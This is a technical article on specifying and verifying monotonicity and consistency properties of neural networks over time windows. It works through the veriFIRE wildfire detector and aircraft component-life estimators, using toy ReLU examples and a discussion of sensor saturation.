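# Specifying and Verifying Consistency and Monotonicity of Neural Networks on Temporal Inputs

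## Background on networks that read time windows and on verification

Neural network verification uses programs called verifiers to try to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a set. The set is usually infinite, such as all images within a certain distance of a given photograph, whereas testing counts a network's mistakes on a finite number of examples. Most verification research has dealt with robustness, the requirement that a small disturbance of the input not change the network's answer.

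Engineers who build detectors and estimators often need other properties, called consistency and monotonicity, which compare the network's outputs on related inputs. A camera system that detects a weak fire should also detect the same fire when it burns more strongly, and an estimator of bearing life should not give a longer life to a more worn bearing. These requirements come up naturally for networks that read several moments at once, because a new fire or a failing part appears in the data as a change over time.

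### Networks that read a window

A trained neural network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. It alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, of which the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

A ReLU lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a minimal example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$, whose graph is flat up to $x = -1/2$ and then rises in a straight line. Large ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces joined at creases, but in many dimensions, and within each piece every ReLU stays either on or off. Although a single ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, a whole network's output can, because the weighted sums between ReLUs may have negative weights.

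A network needs no special machinery to take in time if its input simply holds several moments side by side. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022), in *veriFIRE*, studied an airborne wildfire detector made by the company Elbit Systems, and they treat its deciding network as a function

$$N: \mathbb{R}^{n \times k} \to \mathbb{R},$$

which takes in $k$ consecutive images, one per time step, with $n$ pixels apiece. Together these images form the window. The output is a single score, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $\tau$. In a second paper from the same project, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, worked with windows of two infrared frames, an earlier one without a fire and the current, suspect one. Each frame has 25 × 25 pixels, so $n = 625$, $k = 2$, and the network receives 1,250 numbers.

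The two frames enter the network as channels, like the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph. The first layer is convolutional. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch of both frames together, so the network can compare the earlier frame with the current one from the first layer. Refaeli and colleagues list 1,216 parameters for this layer, which matches 64 filters with 19 parameters each (3 × 3 × 2 weights plus one constant).

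Sensor readings have the same structure. Collins Aerospace has supplied the yearly competition for verifiers with networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. Their input is between 400 and 800 measurements, taken by a set of sensors over several consecutive time steps (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Here $n$ is the number of values per time step rather than the number of pixels, and the network outputs the estimate directly, with no threshold applied.

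A recurrent network instead reads one time step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. A network that reads a fixed window is easier to verify because it has no loop and all $k$ moments are coordinates of one input.

### Queries and their answers

A verifier receives a query, which has three parts: a network $N$, a condition $P$ that describes the allowed inputs, and a condition $Q$ that describes the forbidden outputs. It then searches for an input $x$ with

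$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)),$$

that is, an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one it answers SAT (for "satisfiable") and returns the input as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists it answers UNSAT, and this answer is the proof that the property holds. The third possibility is a timeout, which leaves the question open.

The convention takes some getting used to, because the query contains the opposite of what the user hopes for. Amir and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network and the claim that its output is always greater than 25. The query leaves the input unrestricted and forbids outputs of 25 or less. The answer is SAT, with the input (1, 0), for which the network computes 20, so the claim is false. (Textbooks often write the desired outcome in place of the forbidden one. Albarghouthi does so, and there a counterexample is an input that makes the final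 condition false.)

A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample and look at the result, but accepting an UNSAT answer normally means trusting the verifier. The rules of the 2026 competition reflect this difference. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and lost 150 for a wrong one.

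In practice a query usually takes the form of two files. An ONNX file holds the network, that is, the graph of operations and the trained weights, in a format that can also run in deployment. A VNN-LIB file holds the property. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB the variables X0, X1 and so on stand for the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for the outputs, and the file lists assertions that a counterexample would have to meet. For a network with two inputs and one score, the core of such a file could be:

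```
; allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.6)))
(assert (and (<= 0.1 X1) (<= X1 0.3)))
; forbidden output
(assert (<= Y0 0.5))
```

All the assertions must hold together, so this query is satisfiable if and only if some input in the small rectangle gets a score of 0.5 or less. For the wildfire network, the inputs would run from X0 to X1249. The format cannot mark which of them belong to the earlier frame, so the user has to know how they are arranged.

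Version 1.0 has a more serious limitation for consistency requirements. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it assumes a single network with one input and one output, so a property that compares two runs of the same network cannot be expressed directly. Users have worked around this by merging copies of the network into one ONNX file, but then the file they verify differs from the one they deploy. Roy and colleagues also criticise the lack of a formal syntax, which led solvers to accept incompatible variants of the language. Their version 2.0 fixes both problems.

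### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if no counterexample exists whenever it answers UNSAT. It is complete if it can settle every query given unlimited time and memory. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains the difference using the lowest score that a network $f$ reaches on a set of inputs. A complete method computes this minimum $f_L$ exactly. An incomplete method computes a lower bound $\tilde f_L \le f_L$, which may be far below the true minimum. If $\tilde f_L$ lies above the alarm threshold, the proof is finished. If it lies below, the true minimum may be on either side of the threshold, and the method cannot settle the query.

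A complete verifier can still time out. *E-Globe* (2026) says that complete verifiers scale poorly because exact verification is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. A solver's soundness also may not extend to the deployed network. Many solvers treat the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers, and Roy and colleagues call such solvers unsound with respect to what actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) accordingly introduces MIPVerify and two other tools only as "claimed to be sound and complete". The discrepancy matters most when an output is very close to the boundary of the property. In the 2026 competition, a tool still got its points if its counterexample missed the forbidden region by no more than $10^{-4}$ in the reference run, but the organisers did not use that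 result to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer.

Current verifiers rely mainly on two techniques. The first, relaxation, lets them reason about infinitely many inputs at once. The verifier first calculates a range $[l, u]$ that contains every value a given ReLU can receive. If the range lies wholly on one side of zero, the ReLU acts as a linear function and needs no relaxation. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with two straight lines that enclose it. The upper line passes through the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line is $\lambda z$, which passes through the origin with a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that the verifier may choose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error as the area between these lines and the true function. Any bound that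 follows from the lines is safe, because the enclosure contains everything the ReLU can output. But it also contains values that the ReLU never outputs, and this slack can build up from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to be useful.

Branch and bound reduces the slack by dividing the problem. When a bound is too loose to decide a query, the verifier splits the query in two, either by halving an input range or by assuming that an unstable ReLU is on in one case and off in the other. A ReLU split this way is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier closes a case if the new bound proves the property there, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits again. A sound but incomplete bounding method can thus serve as the core of a complete verifier. However, $s$ unstable ReLUs allow up to $2^s$ combinations of on and off, and *Certified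 Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case running time as exponential for this reason. Good bounds prune most branches early, so the typical case is much faster than the worst case, but how much faster depends heavily on the network and the property.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track of the 2026 competition with 2344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2278.6), PyRAT (1813.6) and NeuralSAT (1725.5). Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The veriFIRE project used Marabou, another sound and complete verifier, in 2022 and α,β-CROWN in 2026.

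### Local robustness and what it leaves out

The property that verifiers check most often is local robustness. A classifier $N$ is robust around an input $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(N(x)) = \mathrm{class}(N(x_0)).$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel may move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. People call the resulting set a ball, although it is shaped like a box. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten digit whose pixels range from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The competition's image benchmarks often use smaller radii, such as 1/255 or 8/255, which correspond to one or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. For a detector that raises an alarm at $x_0$, the conclusion becomes $N(x) \ge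 \tau$, and the forbidden outputs are the scores below $\tau$.

This property is attractive because it requires almost no knowledge of the application, only an example and a radius. But no choice of radius makes it express the requirement that the detector still find a stronger fire.

To see why, take a recorded scene $b$ without a fire and add the signal of a fire, $t$, multiplied by an intensity factor $\alpha$, which gives the input $x(\alpha) = b + \alpha t$. The original fire is $x(1)$, and a stronger one lies at a distance of

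$$\|x(\alpha) - x(1)\|_\infty = (\alpha - 1)\,\|t\|_\infty.$$

Suppose the brightest pixel of the fire adds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball with radius 8/255, or about 0.031, then covers intensities only up to about $\alpha = 1.16$. Refaeli and colleagues wanted guarantees up to $\alpha = 2$, where the distance is 0.2, more than six times the radius.

If the ball around $x(1)$ were large enough to contain $x(2)$, the detector would have to raise an alarm on an empty scene to pass. The ball would need a radius of at least $\|t\|_\infty$, so it would also contain $x(0)$, the background with no fire. This holds for faint fires as well as bright ones, because the distances from $x(1)$ to $x(0)$ and to $x(2)$ shrink together as the fire gets fainter.

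Robustness requires only that the verdict stay the same throughout the ball, whether the fire gets brighter or dimmer. It neither implies monotonicity nor follows from it. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as the fire grows can be robust, even though its score moves the wrong way and might well cross the threshold just outside the ball. A detector whose score rises steadily with the fire can still fail a robustness check, because the ball allows all 1,250 numbers to change independently, including in patterns that no fire would cause.

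Amir and colleagues report that local robustness proved "of limited interest to potential clients" of the wildfire system. Clients may instead want assurance that if the platform detects a small wildfire in a given scene, it will also detect a stronger one there. This is an impression from one company's market, and the paper gives no survey to support it. Other industrial users still consider robustness. The Collins Aerospace benchmark for component life includes both robustness and monotonicity queries, which makes sense for an estimator that must handle noisy sensor data.

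## Stating that a stronger signal must not lower the score

A detector that finds a fire must also find a stronger one. To state this requirement precisely, an engineer must define which inputs show the same scene with a stronger fire and how their scores must compare. The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses the simulator that produces its training data to determine which inputs qualify. Its 2022 and 2026 papers define the required comparison between scores differently.

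### The detector and its simulator

The wildfire system contains two neural networks. The first reads the stream of infrared images from the aircraft and cuts out a small crop around anything suspicious. The second scores each crop, and the system compares that score with the alarm threshold $\tau$. Refaeli and colleagues verify only the second network, which is meant to recognise new fires whose signal is only slightly stronger than background clutter and sensor noise. They write that Elbit is considering the system for use on aerial vehicles, but also that the networks already run in the operational system, so it is unclear how far deployment has gone.

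Software aligns the earlier frame of each crop with the current one before both go to the second network. If a weak fire already shows in the earlier frame, a separate preprocessing step is meant to reduce its effect. The network's input can therefore be assumed to show a fire only in the current frame.

The project trains and evaluates the network on synthetic fires. The simulator takes two consecutive fire-free frames from Elbit's flight recordings, $b = (b_1, b_2)$, and adds a normalized target pattern $t$ to the second one. This step is called planting. Because the fire enters only the current frame, the input $b + \alpha t$ takes the form

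$$x(\alpha; b, t) = (b_1,\; b_2 + \alpha t).$$

The original fire, $x(1; b, t)$, is the baseline. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens the planted fire but does not represent time. The inputs $x(1)$ and $x(2)$ show the same moment with a weaker and a stronger new fire, and neither has a fire in the earlier frame. A fire that had been burning for a while would appear in both frames, so a guarantee about $x(\alpha)$ covers it only to the extent that the preprocessing removes it from the earlier frame. The guarantee also depends on the first network, which has to propose the crop before the second can score it.

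### Why a sum is acceptable for a small fire

Planting treats the current frame as the scene plus the fire. Amir and colleagues accept this simplification because an early fire is smaller than a pixel, adding a signal to a background is common practice, and their clients accept it. The physics of infrared sensing supports the first reason.

Matson and Dozier (1981), in *Identification of Subresolution High Temperature Sources Using a Thermal IR Sensor*, used satellite images with pixels 1.1 km across to find steel mills and gas flares that were much smaller than a pixel. They modelled the radiance of a pixel, which is the infrared energy it sends towards the sensor, as a weighted average. If a hot source fills a fraction $p$ of the pixel and ground fills the rest, then

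$$L = p\,L_{\text{hot}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{ground}} = L_{\text{ground}} + p\,(L_{\text{hot}} - L_{\text{ground}}).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as planting, a background plus a multiple of a fixed signal, with $p$ in the role of $\alpha$. In their examples, $p$ ranged from 0.07% for a gas flare in the Persian Gulf area to 1.44% for a steel plant in Detroit. The flare burned at about 790 K and raised its pixel's reading from about 279 K to 321 K. Such a small source can do this because, by Planck's law, a surface at 790 K radiates roughly 6,500 times as strongly as one at 279 K at the 3.8 μm wavelength used.

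Later work on fires uses the same arithmetic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Thermodynamically constrained retrieval algorithm to estimate subpixel fire properties* that satellites can detect an active fire covering less than 0.1% of a pixel. A standard way to estimate the fire's power starts from the difference in radiance between the fire pixel and the adjacent background.

The sum is exact only if the added signal is the excess over the ground it hides, which depends on the ground. The simulator adds a pattern that does not depend on the background. Theiler (2020), in *Generalized likelihood ratio test detector for a modified replacement model target*, distinguishes the additive model, $x = z + \alpha t$, from the replacement model, $x = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha t$, where $z$ is the background. The additive model suits targets whose strength varies with properties such as temperature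 or gas concentration. The replacement model suits an opaque object that covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixel. For a hot fire seen at 3.8 μm, the choice of model hardly matters because the hidden ground would have contributed only about 1/6,500 as much radiance as the fire. At 11 μm, the same fire is only about 25 times as radiant as the same ground, so ignoring the hidden ground overstates the signal by about 4%.

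The units matter more, because software often converts radiances, which add, into brightness temperatures, which do not. By the formula above, the gas flare raises its pixel by about 40 K, but a second flare of the same size in the same pixel would add only about 17 K. Planting is physically correct if the network's input pixel values are proportional to radiance.

Keeping the shape of $t$ fixed is also justified when the fire is small. Refaeli and colleagues explain that a fire smaller than a pixel looks almost like a point, so the blur of the optics, rather than the fire's size, determines how its energy spreads over neighbouring pixels. If such a fire doubles in strength without moving, the signal it adds to each of these pixels also doubles, so the pattern keeps its shape.

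### Pairwise, anchored and threshold forms

In 2022, Amir and colleagues defined consistency at two levels. A network $f$ is locally consistent for a background $b$ and a target pattern $t$ if a stronger version of the fire never gets a lower score:

$$\forall \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2:\quad f(x(\alpha_1; b, t)) \ge f(x(\alpha_2; b, t)).$$

A network is globally consistent if it is locally consistent for every admissible background $b \in B$ and every target pattern $t \in T$. "Local" here refers to one scene and one pattern, not to a small ball around an input. The definitions put no upper limit on the intensity. Proving global consistency is a much larger task because the verifier must reason about unknown backgrounds as well as unknown intensities.

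Refaeli and colleagues begin with the same requirement, pairwise monotonicity, restricted to intensities between 1 and a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$. What they verify, however, is anchored monotonicity, in which every intensity is compared only with the baseline:

$$\forall \alpha \in [1, \alpha_{\max}]:\quad f(x(\alpha; b, t)) \ge f(x(1; b, t)).$$

This form is convenient because the right-hand side is a number that can be computed in advance, so only one intensity is unknown. In the 2026 paper, a network that satisfies this condition for all $\alpha \ge 1$ is called "locally intensity-consistent", so "consistent" means a weaker property there than in the 2022 paper.

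Neither form contains the alarm threshold. Detection preservation does:

$$\forall \alpha \in [1, \alpha_{\max}]:\quad f(x(\alpha; b, t)) \ge \tau.$$

For a fixed scene and pattern, we write $g(\alpha)$ for the score $f(x(\alpha; b, t))$. We can then prove the relations between the three properties in a few lines.

Pairwise monotonicity implies anchored monotonicity. The pairwise form holds for all pairs of intensities in the range, so setting $\alpha_2 = 1$ gives $g(\alpha_1) \ge g(1)$ for every $\alpha_1$.

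Anchored monotonicity implies detection preservation if the system detects the baseline fire, because then $g(\alpha) \ge g(1) \ge \tau$ throughout the range. If the system misses the baseline fire, detection preservation fails because the range includes $\alpha = 1$. In that case, a proof of anchored monotonicity does not guarantee that the system will detect a stronger fire.

Neither implication holds in reverse. A score can stay above its starting value and still dip as the signal gets stronger, and it can fall below its starting value while staying above the threshold. Refaeli and colleagues found violations of the anchored form for 877 of 2,011 background-target pairs. By the first implication, these pairs also violate the pairwise form. For the other 1,134 pairs, which have a proof of the anchored form, the pairwise form remains open.

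### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one pixel per frame is enough to show how the forms come apart. Its inputs are $x_1$ from the earlier frame and $x_2$ from the current frame, and it works with their difference $d = x_2 - x_1$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1.2) + 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1.6).$$

This is an ordinary network with three ReLUs in one hidden layer. Up to $d = 1.2$, only the first ReLU is on, and the score rises with slope 1. Between 1.2 and 1.6, the second ReLU is also on, and its negative weight changes the slope to $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$. Above 1.6, the third ReLU cancels this effect, so the slope returns to 1.

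For the background $b = (3, 3)$ and the pattern $t = 1$, we get $d = (3 + \alpha) - 3 = \alpha$. The alarm threshold is $\tau = 1.1$, and the scores are as follows.

| Intensity α | Score | Alarm at τ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| 1.6 | 1.04 | no |
| 2 | 1.44 | yes |

The score is linear between these intensities, so its minimum on $[1, 2]$ is one of the four values. That minimum is 1, the baseline score, so anchored monotonicity holds. Pairwise monotonicity fails because the fire at 1.6 is stronger than the fire at 1.2 but scores 0.16 lower.

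With this threshold, the system finds fires with intensities from 1.1 to 1.45, misses those between 1.45 and 1.66 because of the dip, and finds those above 1.66. A client who wanted a detector that finds a stronger fire whenever it finds a weaker one would reject this network, although it passes the anchored test. The test does not catch the problem because the baseline fire's score of 1 is below the threshold.

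Suppose the simulator normalized its patterns differently, so that the fire with $d = 1.2$ was the baseline. Anchored monotonicity would then fail, even with the same network and scene, because the score falls from 1.2 to 1.04 as the fire grows. An anchored result therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Pairwise monotonicity avoids this dependence because it is equivalent to anchored monotonicity from every baseline in the range. The example also shows that detection preservation does not imply anchored monotonicity, since with $\tau = 1$ detection preservation would still hold from the new baseline up to $d = 2$.

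For the same network, a local result for one scene may not hold for another. If the current frame is slightly brighter than the earlier one without a fire, say $b = (3, 3.2)$, then $d = 0.2 + \alpha$. The score starts at 1.2 for $\alpha = 1$ and drops to 1.04 at $\alpha = 1.4$, so even the anchored form fails. With $b = (3, 3.6)$, the range starts at $d = 1.6$, past the interval where the score falls, so the pairwise form holds. Real crops could contain such differences, for instance where a warm edge is slightly misaligned between the frames.

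The example also shows why the preprocessing matters. If a fire of strength 1 is already present in the earlier frame and has grown to 1.2 in the current one, the inputs are 4 and 4.2, and the score is only 0.2 because the network responds to the change between the frames. No property of $x(\alpha)$ with a fire-free first frame covers this case.

### Score or decision

The clients' requirement concerns alarms, so the most literal translation uses the threshold on both sides:

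$$\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ \text{ and } \ g(\alpha_2) \ge \tau \ \Longrightarrow\ g(\alpha_1) \ge \tau.$$

Under this condition, once a fire is strong enough to trigger the alarm, every stronger version triggers it too. If the system detects the baseline fire, this is the same as detection preservation. The condition is weaker than pairwise monotonicity because the score may dip as long as it does not fall back below $\tau$. The toy network satisfies the condition on $b = (3, 3)$ when $\tau = 0.9$, since every fire in the range then triggers the alarm.

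A specifier may still prefer the raw score because $\tau$ can change. Refaeli and colleagues set it by running the detector on extensive recordings without fires and choosing a threshold that keeps the average rate of false alarms within the operational requirement. If the requirement changes, so does the threshold, and a proof that uses the old $\tau$ may no longer apply, while a pairwise proof remains valid. Pairwise monotonicity holds exactly when the condition on alarms holds for every threshold. Setting $\tau = g(\alpha_2)$ shows that the condition on alarms implies pairwise monotonicity.

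A drawback of querying raw scores is that harmless dips count as failures. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 violates monotonicity just as a drop across the threshold does. For a sensor that alerts firefighters, the condition on alarms seems the better acceptance test. The raw-score form is more useful to developers who want to know where the network behaves oddly.

### Tolerance for small drops

Between these positions lies a monotonicity requirement with a tolerance $\eta$:

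$$\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ \Longrightarrow\ g(\alpha_1) \ge g(\alpha_2) - \eta.$$

Some tolerance is useful in practice even if the specifier wants strict monotonicity. At $\alpha = 1$ the anchored form compares the baseline score with itself, so the margin is zero and a rounding difference between two programs can look like a violation. The formulas of Refaeli and colleagues contain no tolerance.

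With a larger tolerance, a network can pass the pairwise test and still miss a fire, as the toy network does at 1.6 when $\eta = 0.16$ and $\tau = 1.1$. To prevent this, the specifier can also require the baseline score to satisfy $g(1) \ge \tau + \eta$, so that a drop of at most $\eta$ cannot take the score below $\tau$. The tolerance should apply to all pairs of intensities. If it applied only to neighbouring grid points, a score could fall by $\eta$ at each of ten steps, or $10\eta$ in total.

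The meaning of $\eta$ depends on where in the network it applies. Amir and colleagues describe a network that ends in a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which maps any number $z$ to a score between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, monotonicity before it and after it are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the same tolerance has different effects in the two places. A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 after the sigmoid corresponds to a drop of 0.04 before it, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 corresponds to about 0.70. A fixed tolerance on the final score therefore allows a much larger drop in $z$ for confident detections.

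### The range of intensities and the limits of the sensor

The 2022 and 2026 definitions set no upper limit on $\alpha$, but the monotonicity experiments stop at $\alpha_{\max} = 2$. A proof on $[1, 2]$ does not cover a fire three times as strong as the baseline.

In principle, monotonicity can be verified on an unbounded range for a network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum operations. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves along a straight line and crosses only finitely many boundaries between the network's linear pieces. Beyond the last boundary the score is linear in $\alpha$, so it is enough to check the finite stretch before it and the sign of the slope after it. But on most of the unbounded range the inputs are values that no camera could produce, so we would learn little about the detector from a violation there. For a separate property about blur, Refaeli and colleagues take the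 upper bound on intensity from the limits of the sensor. They give no comparable reason for the value 2.

A saturating sensor returns its maximum reading for every signal above some level, but the planting formula adds the signal without any limit. Suppose the toy network's sensor cannot read more than 4.5. For $\alpha \ge 1.5$, the current pixel stays at 4.5, $d$ stays at 1.5, and the score stays at 1.08. With $\tau = 1.1$, the system misses every fire stronger than 1.45, whereas without saturation it would detect fires again above 1.66. Verification with the unclipped formula would therefore be correct about the network but would wrongly imply that the system detects the strongest fires.

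Some instruments can report a low value when the signal is very strong. Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *The New VIIRS 375 m active fire detection data product*, describe an imager on weather satellites whose main fire channel saturates at 367 K. In the core of very large wildfires, the signal went so far past this limit that the digital count wrapped around, and the pixel could show 208 K, the bottom of the channel's range. They also found artificially low readings flagged as "good quality", and suspected that onboard processing had averaged saturated and unsaturated pixels. Seaman and Torres (2024), in *VIIRS Fire Temperature RGB Quick Guide*, warn that fires above about 500 K can cause the wrap-around.

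With such a sensor, a stronger fire can produce a darker pixel. If the current pixel in the toy example wrapped around to 0, $d$ would be $-3$ and the most dangerous fire would get a score of 0, the lowest possible. Making the network monotone in its pixel values would not help. The satellite's fire product has explicit rules that classify saturated and wrapped-around pixels as high-confidence fires, according to *Collection 2 Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) 375-m Active Fire Product* (Schroeder, Giglio and Hall, 2025). The 2014 paper explains that software can recognise these pixels because a second infrared channel shows a higher temperature than the first, whereas for an unsaturated fire it shows a lower one. Elbit's second network cannot make that comparison because it receives only one value per pixel and frame.

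An airborne camera might not wrap around, and its limits may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues give saturation temperatures of 400 K for the 3.9 μm channel of the GOES weather satellites and about 483 K for a comparable channel of MASTER, an airborne NASA instrument. The specifier has to find out how the sensor in use behaves, then either end the range before saturation or include the clipping in the planting formula.

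### Large fires

Even with a perfect sensor, multiplying $t$ by $\alpha = 10$ represents a point-like fire ten times as bright in the same few pixels, not a large fire. A real fire that outgrows a pixel spreads into others, which changes the shape of its signal. It also burns unevenly. Zhang and colleagues criticise the usual assumption that a fire has a single temperature within a pixel, because active fire areas are normally a mixture of flaming and smouldering parts. While the whole fire fits inside one pixel, a single-channel camera measures only the total, so one factor $\alpha$ can represent it. Once the fire extends over several pixels, the hotter and cooler parts brighten different pixels by different amounts, and no multiple of the original pattern reproduces the result.

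This restriction is tolerable for Elbit's purpose, which is to detect fires early from a long distance. Doubling the signal of a point-like fire also stays close to the conditions in which the sum is accurate. To extend the guarantee to established fires, the project would have to plant other patterns, such as wide or irregular ones, and define which version of each counts as the stronger fire.

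## Monotonicity in sensor windows and over time

The intensity factor $\alpha$ changes only the current frame of the wildfire detector's window, but wear in a bearing affects every reading in the window and grows as the window moves forward. An engineer who asks for a "monotone" life estimator may therefore mean that the estimate is monotone in the sensor's values, that it is monotone over time, or that the sensor signal itself only rises. Proving one of these does not prove the others.

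### Values, time and the signal itself

Let $u_t$ be the reading of one sensor channel at time step $t$, for instance a vibration level that is higher in a more worn bearing. The network reads the last $k$ readings,

$$W_t = (u_{t-k+1}, \dots, u_t),$$

and outputs $R(W_t)$, the estimated remaining useful life (RUL).

Value monotonicity means that higher readings never give a longer life. To state it we need an order on sequences, and the usual choice is the pointwise order: $V \le W$ if $V_i \le W_i$ at every position $i$. The requirement is then

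$$V \le W \ \Longrightarrow\ R(W) \le R(V).$$

The two windows may come from different bearings or from different years.

Temporal monotonicity means that the estimate does not rise as the window slides along one bearing's history:

$$R(W_{t+1}) \le R(W_t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The third meaning is that the channel itself rises:

$$u_{t+1} \ge u_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This last formula is an assumption about bearings and sensors. Engineers can test it on recordings, but a network verifier cannot prove it because the formula does not contain the network.

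Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) distinguish two of these meanings in a footnote to *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Their estimator predicts a component's life from condition indicators, which are numbers that track the component's health. The first meaning is that an indicator's values are monotonic within a window, and the second is that the estimated life is monotonic with respect to an indicator.

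A degradation indicator can be useful without rising steadily. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes an indicator for a bearing's cage, the part that keeps the rolling elements apart. The indicator carried information about degradation throughout the bearing's operating life, but it would score poorly on conventional monotonicity metrics.

### How the three are related

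If the estimator has value monotonicity and the channel rises, temporal monotonicity follows. Position $i$ of the window $W_t$ holds the reading $u_{t-k+i}$, and the same position of $W_{t+1}$ holds the next reading, $u_{t-k+i+1}$. In a rising channel, the next reading is at least as high at every position, so $W_t \le W_{t+1}$, and value monotonicity gives $R(W_{t+1}) \le R(W_t)$.

If the window also contains a channel such as shaft speed or load, the argument needs one more condition. A higher speed reading need not always shorten the estimate, so the sensible order compares only windows with equal speeds at corresponding positions. $W_t$ and $W_{t+1}$ are then comparable only if the speed stays constant over all the steps they cover.

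Value monotonicity alone is not enough. Take $k = 3$ and the estimator

$$R(W) = 100 - 4\,(W_1 + W_2 + W_3)$$

in hours, which clearly has value monotonicity. The readings 4, 5, 6 give 40 hours. If the sensor then dips to 2, the window becomes 5, 6, 2 and the estimate rises to 48. A dip to 5 would have done no harm, because this estimator depends on the sum, and the sum falls only if the new reading is lower than the one that leaves the window.

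The effect of a dip can also come later. The estimator $100 - 10\max(W)$ also has value monotonicity, and a ReLU network can compute it. If the readings are 5 except for a single 9, the estimate drops from 50 hours to 10 when the 9 arrives and stays there for three steps. It returns to 50 when the 9 leaves the window, even though the sensor reading does not change at that moment.

Temporal monotonicity does not imply value monotonicity either, even if we test it on every possible rising signal. A network with $k = 2$ shows this:

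$$R(x_1, x_2) = 100 - 10\,x_1 - 10\,g(x_2 - x_1),$$

$$g(d) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d-2).$$

The function $g$ is a small triangle. It climbs from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at $d = 2$ and stays there. For rising readings $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$, the estimate changes by

$$-10\,\big[(u_2 - u_1) - g(u_2 - u_1)\big] - 10\,g(u_3 - u_2)$$

when the window slides. Neither term can be positive, because $0 \le g(d) \le d$ for every $d \ge 0$. So the estimate never rises along any rising history. But the window (0, 1) gets 90 hours and the window (0, 2) gets 100. An operator who followed either bearing over time would find nothing wrong, while an operator who compared the two would see the one with the higher reading get the longer life.

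This gap disappears when $k = 1$, because then any two ordered inputs could be successive readings. The turbofan estimator in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) has this form. It computes its output from 13 numbers per cycle and stores no state. The paper claims monotonicity for it only under stated conditions and does not present this as proved, since no solver was run.

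Developers can aim for either property in training. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) uses a penalty for each. Its networks estimate the fraction of its life that a power-electronics module has used up, so their output should rise. One penalty applies when the estimate falls as a cumulative input grows, and the other when it falls from one point in the sequence to the next.

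### Choosing an order on windows

The pointwise order can be wrong for a network that uses trends. The window (5, 5) is at least as high as (1, 5) at every position, so value monotonicity requires the network to predict no more remaining life for (5, 5) than for (1, 5). Yet a bearing whose vibration has just jumped from 1 to 5 may be in more danger than one that has run steadily at 5, perhaps because of how the steady one was mounted.

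An estimator that uses only the trend, such as $100 - 10(x_2 - x_1)$, fails value monotonicity for this reason. It also fails temporal monotonicity on a rising channel. For the readings 1, 5, 6, its estimate rises from 60 hours to 90 because the wear grows more slowly in the second step.

The wildfire detector has the same difficulty, because brightening both frames does not make a new fire more evident. The order that corresponds to planting compares windows that have the same earlier frame and whose current frames differ by a multiple of the target pattern.

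For a sensor channel, a narrower order than the pointwise one raises every reading by the same amount $c$:

$$W = V + (c, c, \dots, c), \qquad c \ge 0.$$

A uniform shift keeps the trend intact, which makes the requirement easier to defend. The requirement is also easier to verify for a given window, because only $c$ is unknown. However, the next window is a uniform shift of the current one only if the signal grows linearly, so a proof for uniform shifts covers temporal monotonicity only for such signals.

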